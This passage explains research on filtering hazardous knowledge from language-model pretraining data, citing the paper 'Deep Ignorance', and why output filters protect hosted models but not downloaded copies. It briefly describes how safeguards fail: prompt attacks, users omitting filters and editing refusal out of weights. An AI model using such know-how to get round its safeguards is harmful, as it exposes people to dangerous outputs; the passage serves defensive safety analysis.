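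Many harmful requests need no rare knowledge. Nearly any capable model can write a threatening message or a fraudulent email, even if a few scientific topics are removed from its training data. Other studies cited in *Deep Ignorance* filtered out toxic text, and after safety training the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

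A developer has to decide what to filter before pretraining, and this also affects legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who may need some of the same virology as someone planning an attack. The evidence comes from multiple-choice and similar tests on fairly weak models with 6.9 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from related science.

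### Why filters protect hosted models but not downloaded ones

On a hosted model, a separate filter checks requests and answers even if the model no longer refuses. If the filter catches 95% of harmful answers, only 5% of those produced by a model that never refuses will reach the user.

Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filter, which raises the share to 100%. A developer could try to train the filter's judgement into the weights, but users could then edit it there, as they can edit refusal.

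*Deep Ignorance* notes that hosted filters can greatly reduce the success of prompt attacks but are unlikely to eliminate it. Brugere and colleagues add that a host can limit the number of requests and withdraw a user's access.

A host can also offset some of the drawbacks of filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could leave hazardous knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. The model's ability to use supplied text is a weakness in a downloaded copy, but here it would let the company help a vaccine researcher without giving everyone the same information.
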